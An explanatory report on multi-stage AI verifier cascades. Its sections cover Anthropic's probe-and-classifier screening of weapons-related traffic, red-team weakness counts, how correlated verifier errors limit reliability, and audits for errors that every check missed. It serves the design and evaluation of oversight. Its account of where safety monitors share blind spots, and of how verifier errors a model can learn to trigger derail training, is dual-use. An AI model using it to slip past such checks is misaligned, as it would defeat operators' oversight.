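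To examine the overlap in errors, Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes from each of the seven sets that mostly use rating scales. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these items, or 96.0%. If their errors were independent of Jev's, the expected rate would be about 50.3%. That baseline allows for how often each model gives the same wrong rating on similar items, so a shared tendency to mark harshly does not explain the whole excess. Disagreement among the human raters may explain some of it, since most of these items had split ratings.

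This overlap explains why a cascade saves money without improving accuracy. It keeps the verdicts in which Jev is most confident. When those verdicts are wrong, the more expensive model would usually have made the same mistake, so escalating them would correct few errors and keeping them loses little accuracy. In both September studies, starting the cascade with Jev mainly reduced cost.

### Screening an AI system's traffic

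*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange, which consists of a user's prompt and the model's response. The probe computes a weighted sum of internal numbers that the model already produces while writing, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse it.

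The probe's threshold can be set low because an alarm only sends the exchange to the classifier for a second check. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. If the probe had refused every exchange it escalated, it would have refused about 110 times as many. Missing a harmful exchange is more serious than a false alarm because the classifier never checks what the probe lets through.

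| System | Relative computation | Refusal rate on real traffic | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier on every exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final system used about 40 times less computation than running one classifier on every exchange. Sending only 5.5% of traffic to the classifier accounts for a factor of about 18, and a more efficient classifier accounts for most of the rest. In the earlier cascade, a small classifier that used a third of the large one's computation screened everything and escalated about 10%, for an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of a full check per exchange. Replacing the small classifier with the probe, which uses almost no computation, reduced the average to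 about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much.

The errors are harder to measure than the saving. The refusal rate of 0.05% of traffic includes justified refusals, so it is only an upper limit on wrongful ones. The two systems that the probe replaced had a slightly lower total refusal rate. Ordinary traffic had no gold labels, so the trial could not measure how many harmful exchanges passed.

The evidence on missed harm comes from testers Anthropic paid to look for weaknesses. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the earlier cascade. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, so finding one does not show that the final system is stronger, but it does suggest that the large saving did not make the system much weaker. No tester found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

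### Deciding how many radiologists read a mammogram

Some cascades use the first check only to decide how much human attention each case gets. In Sweden's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this procedure or to AI-supported screening, in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Because a radiologist still read every examination, the cascade could save only second readings, which is at most about half the workload.

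*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports a 44% fall in reading workload, which is close to that limit. Radiologists also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and that are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI support would raise this rate by 20% or more, and ruled out such an increase. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women.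 The difference could be due to chance.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, was 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Screening missed 19.5% of cancers with AI support and 26.2% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists called back 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the standard group, with a false alarm rate of 1.5% in both.

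This is stronger evidence than the simulations of Jev, because the trial assigned patients at random and followed them for long enough to count missed cancers. However, the trial does not isolate the effect of the cascade, because the software also showed radiologists its risk scores and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. This help probably explains much of the rise in detection, since removing a second reader would not by itself make the first one find more cancers. A hospital that used the score only to cut second readings should not expect the same result.

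### Screening proposed proofs

An AI system can produce hundreds of mathematical proofs quickly, but experts may need hours to find the flaw in a plausible one. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used a cascade to address this problem. Its AI system attempted 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. An AI verifier checked the proposed solutions in ordinary mathematical language, and mathematicians then examined those that passed.

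| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that passed the AI verifier | 212 |
| Solutions left after the first human check | 27 |
| Correct solutions to the intended problem | 13 |
| New solutions | 4 |

The AI verifier reduced the mathematicians' reading by 70%, but most of what it passed was wrong. Of 200 graded solutions, 137 had serious flaws. Another 50 were technically correct but solved an unintended version of the problem, often a trivial one. Only 13, or 6.5%, were correct and answered the question Erdős intended. Mathematicians had to consider about 16 solutions to find each of these, and 53 to find each one that was new.

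That released-error rate would be unacceptable if the AI verifier made the final decision, but the verifier was still useful as a first filter because people checked everything it passed. The quick first human check then ruled out many of those solutions, leaving only 27 for closer study. The AI verifier's false rejection rate can't be calculated from these figures because the mathematicians graded only solutions it had passed, so any correct solutions it rejected went unnoticed.

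The last stage checked whether a correct solution was new, which the proof itself cannot show. Most of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, and Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had remained "open" through obscurity rather than difficulty. The paper's abstract gives five new solutions, but its revised text gives four, as does *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). One solution, to Problem 935, turned out to be an independent rediscovery.

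Formal proof can replace much of the human checking. According to the *Notes*, OpenAI published results on ten open problems in August 2026, all with certificates from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. People then need to check only that the formal statement expresses the intended problem and that nobody has solved it before. Lean cannot check for earlier solutions. The *Notes* also describe GPT-5.2 Pro's proofs of several Erdős problems, which another AI system translated into Lean. One of the problems turned out to come from a 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team.

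## Do more verifiers help if they make the same mistakes?

Extra verifiers help much less when they make the same mistakes, and they can make the released outputs worse on average. They help most when their errors are independent, meaning that one verifier's mistake on a wrong output doesn't make another's more likely. If each of k such verifiers accepts a share p of wrong outputs, all k accept a share pᵏ. For example, three verifiers that each accept 30% of wrong patches would all accept only 0.3³ = 2.7% of them.

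### Independent errors

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) expresses the same idea in terms of odds, the probability that an output is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong. As in the rule for overturning a vote, each acceptance multiplies these odds by the verifier's likelihood ratio, β/α, where β is the share of correct outputs the verifier accepts and α is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Each acceptance therefore adds log(β/α) to the log-odds.

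In Aksu's example, 55% of outputs are correct, so the odds that an output is correct are 1.22. Each verifier accepts 80% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, so each acceptance multiplies the odds by 4. After five acceptances the odds are about 1,250, or a 99.9% chance of being correct. Majority voting among independent attempts, each right 55% of the time, would need about 1,400 attempts to do as well. But only 0.8⁵ = 33% of correct outputs pass all five checks, so the system has to generate more attempts or abstain often.

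The Odds Law is a theorem that holds only if the verifiers' errors are independent once we know whether the output is correct. In a simulation in the companion paper *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026), two checks raised reliability from 55% to 98%, and four raised it to 99.9%. The simulation is built on the same model as the theorem, so its results confirm the arithmetic but are not evidence about real verifiers. Aksu also proves that verifiers working from the same evidence cannot beat the best single decision based on that evidence, and leaves open what happens when verifiers' errors overlap only partly.

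Dong, Yao and Dong (2026), in *MAVERICK*, base a working system on the multiplication. Three AI agents check whether a reference is real, each using different evidence sources, thresholds and criteria. The system releases a reference automatically only if all three agree, and sends ambiguous cases to a person. In a test on 5,094 references, it reached a clear verdict on 93.4% and accepted none of the 1,280 fabricated ones. Pilots with 400 cases, covering legal citations and clinical trial registrations, also produced no undetected errors.

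These are good results, but they do not show that the agents' error rates multiply. Dong and colleagues describe the results as consistent with a predicted false acceptance rate of at most 0.0024%. Finding no errors in 1,280 cases shows only that the rate is below about 0.23% at 95% confidence, and that limit is roughly 100 times the predicted one. One very good agent could also have rejected every fabricated reference on its own.

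### Errors that survive are harder to catch

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, addresses the question Aksu left open with a model in which some wrong outputs are more likely to pass checks than others. A patch that crashes on every input will rarely pass a check, while one that fails only in leap years may pass nearly every time. Every check accepts a given wrong output with the same probability, α, which varies from output to output.

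The first check therefore removes mostly easy errors. The errors that remain tend to have a high α, so the second check accepts a larger share of the errors it receives than the first did, and the third accepts a larger share still.

Han measures the overlap by the correlation ρ between two checks' verdicts on the same randomly chosen wrong output. If all wrong outputs are equally hard to catch, ρ is 0 and the errors are independent. If each one either always passes or never does, ρ is 1, and a second check adds nothing. To get exact figures, Han assumes that α follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). After j checks, the next check accepts this share of the surviving wrong outputs:

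(a + j)/(a + b + j).

With a mean false acceptance rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.3, a is 0.7 and b is about 1.63. The first three checks accept 30%, 51% and 62% of the wrong outputs that reach them. Together they let through 9.5% of wrong outputs, about three and a half times the 2.7% expected if their errors were independent.

| Number of checks | Share of remaining errors that the last check accepts | Wrong outputs that pass every check | Prediction if errors were independent |
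|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 15.3% | 9% |
| 3 | 62% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 74% | 4.9% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 86% | 1.8% | 0.0006% |

The independent and correlated predictions for the surviving share are both 30% after one check, so a single check can't reveal the problem. By ten checks, they differ by a factor of about 3,000. Doubling the number of checks squares the surviving share if the checks are independent, but if they are correlated, each doubling eventually cuts it only to about a third of its previous value.

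A weaker verifier can therefore be a better addition if it makes different mistakes. After three of these checks, a fourth of the same kind would reduce the surviving errors from 9.5% to 6.6%. An independent verifier would reduce them to 4.8%, even if it accepts half of all wrong outputs, compared with 30% for each of the existing checks.

All these figures are theoretical. Han has tested the method only on synthetic data, where it recovered the correlation built into the simulation. In principle, an operator can estimate ρ by running a verifier just twice on each output in a set of known errors. Those errors must come from the model that the cascade will check, because a verifier may catch another model's errors much more easily.

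### The ceiling on reliability

More checks cannot help with errors that every verifier always accepts. Suppose such errors make up a share s of all wrong outputs, a share p of incoming outputs is correct, and the cascade never rejects a correct one. However many checks the operator adds, the cascade still releases all the correct outputs, p, and at least (1 − p)s wrong ones. The share of released outputs that are correct can therefore never exceed

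p/(p + (1 − p)s).

If half of incoming outputs are correct and the verifiers all miss the same 10% of the wrong ones, at most 0.5/0.55, or about 91%, of accepted outputs can be correct. By the Odds Law, the cascade can multiply the odds of correctness by at most 1/s, where s is the share of wrong outputs that every verifier misses. Here that limit is 10. Improving the verifiers on the other 90% of errors does not raise it.

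The ceiling is much harder to estimate than the correlation. Han simulated one case in which verifiers always accepted 10% of the wrong outputs, and another in which each verifier had a 97% chance of accepting each of those outputs. The first case has a ceiling of 91% and the second has none, but their data looked nearly identical with five verdicts per output, and telling them apart took 50. The distinction hardly matters for a short cascade, because an error with a 97% chance of passing each check has a 74% chance of passing ten.

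### When another check does harm

So far we have assumed that verifiers never reject a correct output, but real ones do. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make them even more critical.

Han therefore also gives each correct output its own chance of passing a check. Adding a check then improves the released outputs only if it accepts a larger share of the correct outputs that reach it than of the wrong ones. In the next example, half of incoming outputs are correct, and a check accepts on average 67% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. The wrong outputs are the same as before.

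| Number of checks | Correct outputs that pass | Wrong outputs that pass | Share of released outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 33% | 9.5% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 18% | 4.9% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 1.8% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 62.3% |

Reliability peaks at five checks. The sixth accepts 76.5% of the correct outputs that reach it and 77.7% of the wrong ones, so it lowers reliability slightly, and later checks lower it further. The Odds Law would predict 99.97% reliability after ten checks. If every correct output had the same 67% chance of passing each check, reliability would start to fall at the fourth check, which accepts 69% of the remaining wrong outputs.

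This reversal is also theoretical, but a simpler version appears in real data. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) combined a language model with a smaller classifier to decide whether evidence supports or contradicts a scientific claim. If the two disagreed, the system returned "Not Enough Evidence". The language model was right in 76% to 78% of the disagreements and the classifier in only 12% to 14%. With Qwen3 as the language model, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but made 133 correct ones wrong. If the system had abstained instead of answering "Not Enough Evidence", those 133 would have counted as lost coverage rather than errors, but it would still have discarded many more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

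### How much real verifiers overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

Each of the nine judges was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item in 1,000, but they were all wrong on 51.

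To express the overlap as a number of votes, Kohli uses a formula from survey sampling. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges, meaning that their average error rate varies from item to item as much as it would with that many. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

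The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, though an operator would need gold labels to know which judge was best. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

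Unanimous verdicts matter most for a cascade that releases an output only if every verifier accepts it. The nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors were independent, the expected rate would be 0.02%.

Kohli's data also give a rough check on Han's model. The model uses only the average error rate, 32.5%, and the correlation. It predicts that all nine judges would be wrong on about 47 items and right on about 288. The actual numbers were 51 and 290. One dataset of single judgments does not validate the model for cascades, but the model fits these data far better than assuming independence does.

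Several of these models are now old. The right answer to some items is a matter of opinion, but that does not explain the overlap in the judges' errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

Other tasks show similar overlap. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still beat each of its members, so a panel can be useful even when its errors are highly correlated. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six problems out of 198 on which a whole panel agreed on an answer marked wrong, and classified four as real shared errors. Each came from a convention or assumption the models shared, such as reporting the enthalpy of a reaction per mole. No agreement rule could have caught these errors, because every model on the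 panel gave the same answer.

### Does another model family help?

A verifier from another model family helps most when it replaces a model checking its own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. They compared the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepted with the accuracy of the original answers. The improvement was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. When checking another family's answers, verifiers accepted more wrong ones if their own solutions resembled the solver's.

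Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether adding a different model as a reviewer catches more errors, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. One review by the same model in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. A much cheaper model from another developer did no better than the original model. Because the errors were planted, the study also doesn't show how well a model detects its own mistakes, which may be harder.

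Both studies concern the overlap between the verifier and the model that wrote the output. The benefit of adding more verifiers depends on how much their errors overlap with one another, and choosing verifiers from different developers helps much less with that. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each developer left seven judges, equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them.

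Better models may not solve the problem either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a study of 71 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. This happened more often when both models were accurate overall.

Verifiers with different designs can still make the same errors. The language models discussed earlier repeated 96.0% of the most confident mistakes made by Jev, which returns probabilities without writing any text. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested more expensive models from the same three vendors, which repeated 94.8%. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, the original language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident mistakes, compared with the 47.9% expected if errors were independent. Monitoring a model's internal activations may not help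 either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that the errors of probes trained on two models' activations were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers.

Even verifiers designed to be independent may reduce false acceptances less than the multiplication rule predicts. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, four verifiers with separate blind spots reduced the false acceptance rate from 76% to 40%, while the rule predicted about 24%. The reduction was smaller than predicted because the verifiers still made occasional mistakes outside their blind spots.

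### Running the output

Running a program gives evidence that does not depend on a model's opinion of the code, which is why Shu's test-based ballot could correct a panel of judges. But if a model writes the tests after reading the code, the tests can contain the same mistake.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how writing code first affects the tests that five models write. The models wrote programs for three sets of tasks, and the team kept the faulty programs that passed at least half of the reference tests. The models then wrote new tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description alone detected 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference.

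*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when models wrote tests from buggy code, 3.84% of the tests treated the bug as correct behaviour, while only 2.98% failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. A cascade should therefore generate tests from the specification, before the test writer sees the code. This still leaves most of the harder faults undetected, as the 25% figure shows.

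### Outside evidence and human review

A verifier that looks up a fact can catch an error that every model shares, as long as it does not rely on the source of the error. *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested this on 60 financial questions by replacing figures in the evidence given to a small model, Mistral-7B. One check compared the answer with the same altered evidence, and another used evidence from an independent source.

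| Evidence given to the model | No check | Check against the same evidence | Check against independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All with altered figures | 100% | 65% | 23% |

The percentages are wrong answers that the system did not flag. When every passage contained an altered figure, the first check missed most of the errors because it relied on those passages. This is a practical example of Aksu's limit on verifiers that share evidence. The independent check, which used outside evidence, did much better. Neither check helped when the evidence was correct and the model made its own mistakes, so outside evidence removes only one cause of shared errors.

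People also make the same mistakes as each other, though apparently less than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison favours people, because the majority of their own labels defined the right answer. It also does not measure whether people miss the same errors as models, which is what matters when a person is the last verifier in a cascade.

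There is some direct evidence that adding verifiers does not help if they make the same mistakes. The mathematicians who reviewed proposed proofs for Google DeepMind found serious flaws in most of the solutions the AI verifier had passed. Their advantage came from expertise as well as independence, so a hurried or less expert reviewer might have missed many of the same flaws.

Showing reviewers the earlier verdicts may also make their reviews less independent. Song describes an earlier pilot in which AI reviewers that could see previous reviewers' conclusions merely confirmed them. People may be influenced in the same way. The cascade can give a reviewer the evidence and the open question, but withhold the earlier verdicts until the reviewer has decided.

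## How can an operator find the errors that every check missed?

An operator can find these errors by getting gold labels for a random sample of the outputs that the cascade released with confidence. The cascade's ordinary records are a poor substitute because people mostly examine escalated outputs. For example, if a wrong patch passes every check, the records show only that it was accepted, unless someone later reports a fault.

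Medical researchers call the resulting distortion partial verification bias. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain that it arises when only some patients have the reference test that establishes whether they are ill, and the result of the test under study influences who gets the reference test. Doctors rarely order a biopsy for someone whose scan looks normal, so a study of the scan finds few of the cancers that it missed. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, reanalyse a study of a breast cancer test in which only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy.

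### Correcting for the missing labels

Suppose a cascade receives 1,000 outputs. Its first verifier releases 900 and escalates 100 to a reviewer, who finds that 40 of them are wrong. The verifier accepted none of those 40 errors, but the reviewer hasn't checked the 900 outputs it released. Its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs it accepts, could therefore be anything from 0% (if all 900 are correct) to 900/940, or 96% (if all 900 are wrong).

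The operator then draws a random 5% of the released outputs and gets gold labels for them. Three of the 45 are wrong.

| | Outputs | Labelled | Wrong among labelled | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 900 | 45 | 3 | 60 |
| Escalated | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 145 | 43 | 100 |

The raw counts suggest a false acceptance rate of 3/43, or 7%. However, each audited output represents 20 released ones, while each escalated output represents only itself. Weighting the counts accordingly gives

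(3 × 20)/(3 × 20 + 40) = 60/100 = 60%.

The cheap verifier misses more errors than it catches, and the raw counts made it look nearly nine times better than it is.

Begg and Greenes introduced this correction. *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies* (Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) describes it as inverse probability weighting, because it divides each count by the probability that an output in that group received a label. Here the three errors become 3/0.05 = 60, and the 40 become 40/1 = 40.

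The error rate among the directly released outputs is 3/45, or 6.7%. It needs no such correction because the audit sampled those outputs at random. The bias affects rates that combine released and escalated outputs, such as the false acceptance rate.

The correction assumes that an output's chance of being labelled depends only on the verifier's verdict. Errors reported by users violate this assumption because users notice some errors much more easily than others. If the three errors had come from complaints, multiplying them by 20 would have been meaningless. The operator should investigate such reports but leave them out of the estimate unless the random sample also includes those outputs.

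In a cascade with several verifiers, an output's chance of being labeled may depend on the combination of verdicts it received. If so, the weights must depend on that combination too. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three screening tests. If the cascade also rejects outputs without review, the operator has to sample those as well, or wrongful rejections will also stay hidden.

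The labels for both groups should also come from the same source. De Groot and colleagues reanalysed a study of a simple elbow test for fractures. The plan was to X-ray patients who failed the test and telephone the others a week or so later, and the published results treated the two methods as equivalent. But 181 patients who passed had an X-ray anyway. Using those X-rays, de Groot and colleagues found that the test's reliability in ruling out a fracture fell below the 97% that doctors wanted. A cascade has the same problem if people label the escalated outputs and a model labels the audit sample.

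Labels from a single source can still be wrong, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how auditors' errors affect the estimates. Suppose the auditors in the example mark 2% of correct outputs as wrong. After weighting, this would add an average of about 17 false errors to the 60 real ones. Rechecking every error found in the audit takes little work and would remove many of the false ones.

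### How much can three errors show?

The estimate of 60% is very uncertain because it depends on only three errors. The exact 95% interval for 3 errors in 45 runs from 1.4% to 18.3%, or about 13 to 164 errors among the 900 released outputs. The false acceptance rate could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 80%. Even so, the audit establishes that the raw figure of 7% is far too low.

| Errors found in 45 | Estimated errors among released outputs | Estimated false acceptance rate |
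|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 20 | 33% |
| 2 | 40 | 50% |
| 3 | 60 | 60% |
| 4 | 80 | 67% |

An audit that finds no errors is especially easy to misread. As calculated earlier, if all 45 audited outputs are correct, the operator can be 90% confident only that the error rate is at most 5%. The 900 released outputs could still contain as many as 45 errors, which would mean a false acceptance rate of 53%.

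Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same problem in published medical research. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, meaning the test missed no cases. Only 122 of the 435 participants had the reference test, and one missed case among those 122 would have lowered the sensitivity to 70%. In simulated screening studies with 5,000 patients, of whom 10% had the reference test, nominal 95% intervals for the screening test's accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time.

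The operator can narrow the interval only by labeling more outputs. If the operator audited 180 released outputs instead of 45 and found 12 errors, the estimate would still be 60%, but the interval would narrow to roughly 44% to 72%.

### Hiding known answers from the verifier

An operator can measure a blind spot before the cascade goes into use by testing it on problems with known answers. Rajput and colleagues did this with mathematics problems. A cheap model wrote solutions, and the verifier judged them without seeing the reference answers, as it would in normal use. The researchers then used those answers to count the wrong solutions that the verifier had accepted.

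They first varied the answering model and kept GPT-4o mini as the verifier. The verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers to GSM8K problems from the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. Results for the three largest models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, were within the margin of error of each other, so the increase seems to level off.

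Judging by the widths of the reported intervals, released errors rose from roughly 8% to 14% of all answers as the false acceptance rate rose. The higher rate alone would not show this, because a larger model makes fewer mistakes. The largest models still got about 70 of the 300 problems wrong, which is a lot for school mathematics, so the answer-matching program may have marked some correct answers as wrong. The verifier would then have been right to accept them.

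Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found the same pattern in a larger comparison of 15 models judging one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models more often made visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, producing a convincing solution with a wrong answer.

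A better verifier missed far fewer errors. On hard problems from MATH, Rajput and colleagues had three verifiers judge the answers of the 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 also sent 46% of all problems to the expensive model for a new answer, although only 39% of the original answers were wrong.

Most of the expense in Rajput and colleagues' cascade came from using a cheap model that was often wrong, and a better answering model would have reduced it. Even a perfect verifier would have escalated the 39% of problems that the cheap model got wrong. GPT-4.1, the verifier they used, caught about 37 wrong answers per 100 problems and needlessly rejected about 9 correct ones, or 15% of the correct answers. These figures don't support their broader conclusion that a strong verifier cancels a cascade's savings.

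### Retraining on the cascade's own verdicts

Some operators may want to improve the cheap model by training it on the answers a stronger model writes to replace rejected ones. If the cheap model learns from these examples, the cascade should need the stronger model less often.

This training never directly corrects the errors that the verifier accepts. Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems and gets 300 wrong, and the verifier accepts 120 of the wrong answers. The other 180 receive corrections and become training examples, but the 120 do not, because the system treats them as correct. Even if training removed every error the verifier can detect, 12% of answers would still be wrong, and the verifier would reject nothing.

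Rajput and colleagues ran such a loop with the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, using GPT-4o mini as the verifier. In each round, they retrained the original model on all the corrections collected so far. They also calculated the error rate an operator would see, which is the share of delivered answers that the same verifier rejects. This rate stayed near 3%, while the true error rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Without retraining, the true rate stayed near 13%.

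Accepted errors made the cascade's own estimate too low, but the true error rate rose because the training damaged the cheap model. The corrections covered only the problems that were hardest for the model, and their style differed from its own. Rajput and colleagues tried two cheap models and three sources of corrections, including a larger model from the same family, and every combination made the cheap model worse. In some runs, it eventually stopped using the required answer format and got everything wrong.

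These results come from single training runs, so another run might give a different result. The models are also small or old by late 2026 standards, and a more careful training method might have worked. But the gap between 3% and at least 14% is much larger than the expected variation between runs. The measurements of the blind spot involved no training, so they do not share this weakness.

None of these loops improved the model, so Rajput and colleagues simulated one that would. The error rate in the delivered answers fell from 33% to 25% and then stopped falling, while the cascade's own estimate was 4.6%. The rate fell because training on detected errors also corrected some undetected ones. Using accepted answers as training examples led to a worse error rate, 30%, because the model learned some of its own mistakes. The simulation assumes that the verifier accepts everything in a fixed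 region, so the lasting error rate is partly a result of that assumption.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that retraining on data filtered by a verifier helps at first, but that in the long run the model converges on the verifier's knowledge and biases. The proof is for linear regression, which is much simpler than a language model. *EngTrace* (2025) finds that even judges that showed no preference for their own model family accepted 90% to 97% of incorrect steps in most of the engineering solutions they checked.

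*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with imperfect verifiers, reports that random verifier errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the model can learn to trigger can halt its progress or make it collapse. The review also warns that a single audit before training may understate how many wrong answers the verifier will accept later, because the model's answers change as it learns.

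### Random checks in every score range

An audit of a working cascade should give every output a known chance of selection, including those with the highest scores. Selective Strong Verification already makes such random checks to adjust its thresholds. The operator should record each output's selection probability at the time, because each audited output's weight depends on it.

The operator need not sample every output with the same probability. Suppose that the 900 released outputs in the earlier example include 800 with very high scores and 100 just above the threshold, and that each group contains 30 errors. The error rates are then 3.75% and 30%. The best sampling rate for estimating the total number of errors is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is a group's error rate. With 45 labels, the operator would check about 35 of the high-scoring outputs (4.4%) and 10 of the others (10%).

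This reduces the standard error of the estimate by only about 12% compared with an ordinary random sample. An operator can therefore reasonably start with equal probabilities, especially before knowing the error rates. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend estimating those rates with a small random pilot. In their simulations, equal probabilities gave a variance only about 8% higher than the ideal ones did.

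An operator who wanted only to find errors would do better to check the outputs just above the threshold. Using all 45 labels there would find about 14 errors instead of 3. But it would provide no information about the 30 errors with the highest scores, so the operator could not estimate the total. A very low sampling rate causes a different problem. If the operator checks one in 1,000 high-scoring outputs, a single error found among them adds 1,000 to the estimate.

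Operators also tend to check results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear. Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for this. In 200 simulated audits by Ameur and colleagues, a 95% interval was recalculated after each of 3,000 outputs, and it contained the true value after every output in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to remain valid however often one looks, did so in 99.5%, although its final intervals were wider on average.

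*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this protection with uneven sampling. The method gives every item a minimum chance of a human check and raises that chance where the human label is hardest to predict. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot responses, it needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

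### Planted errors

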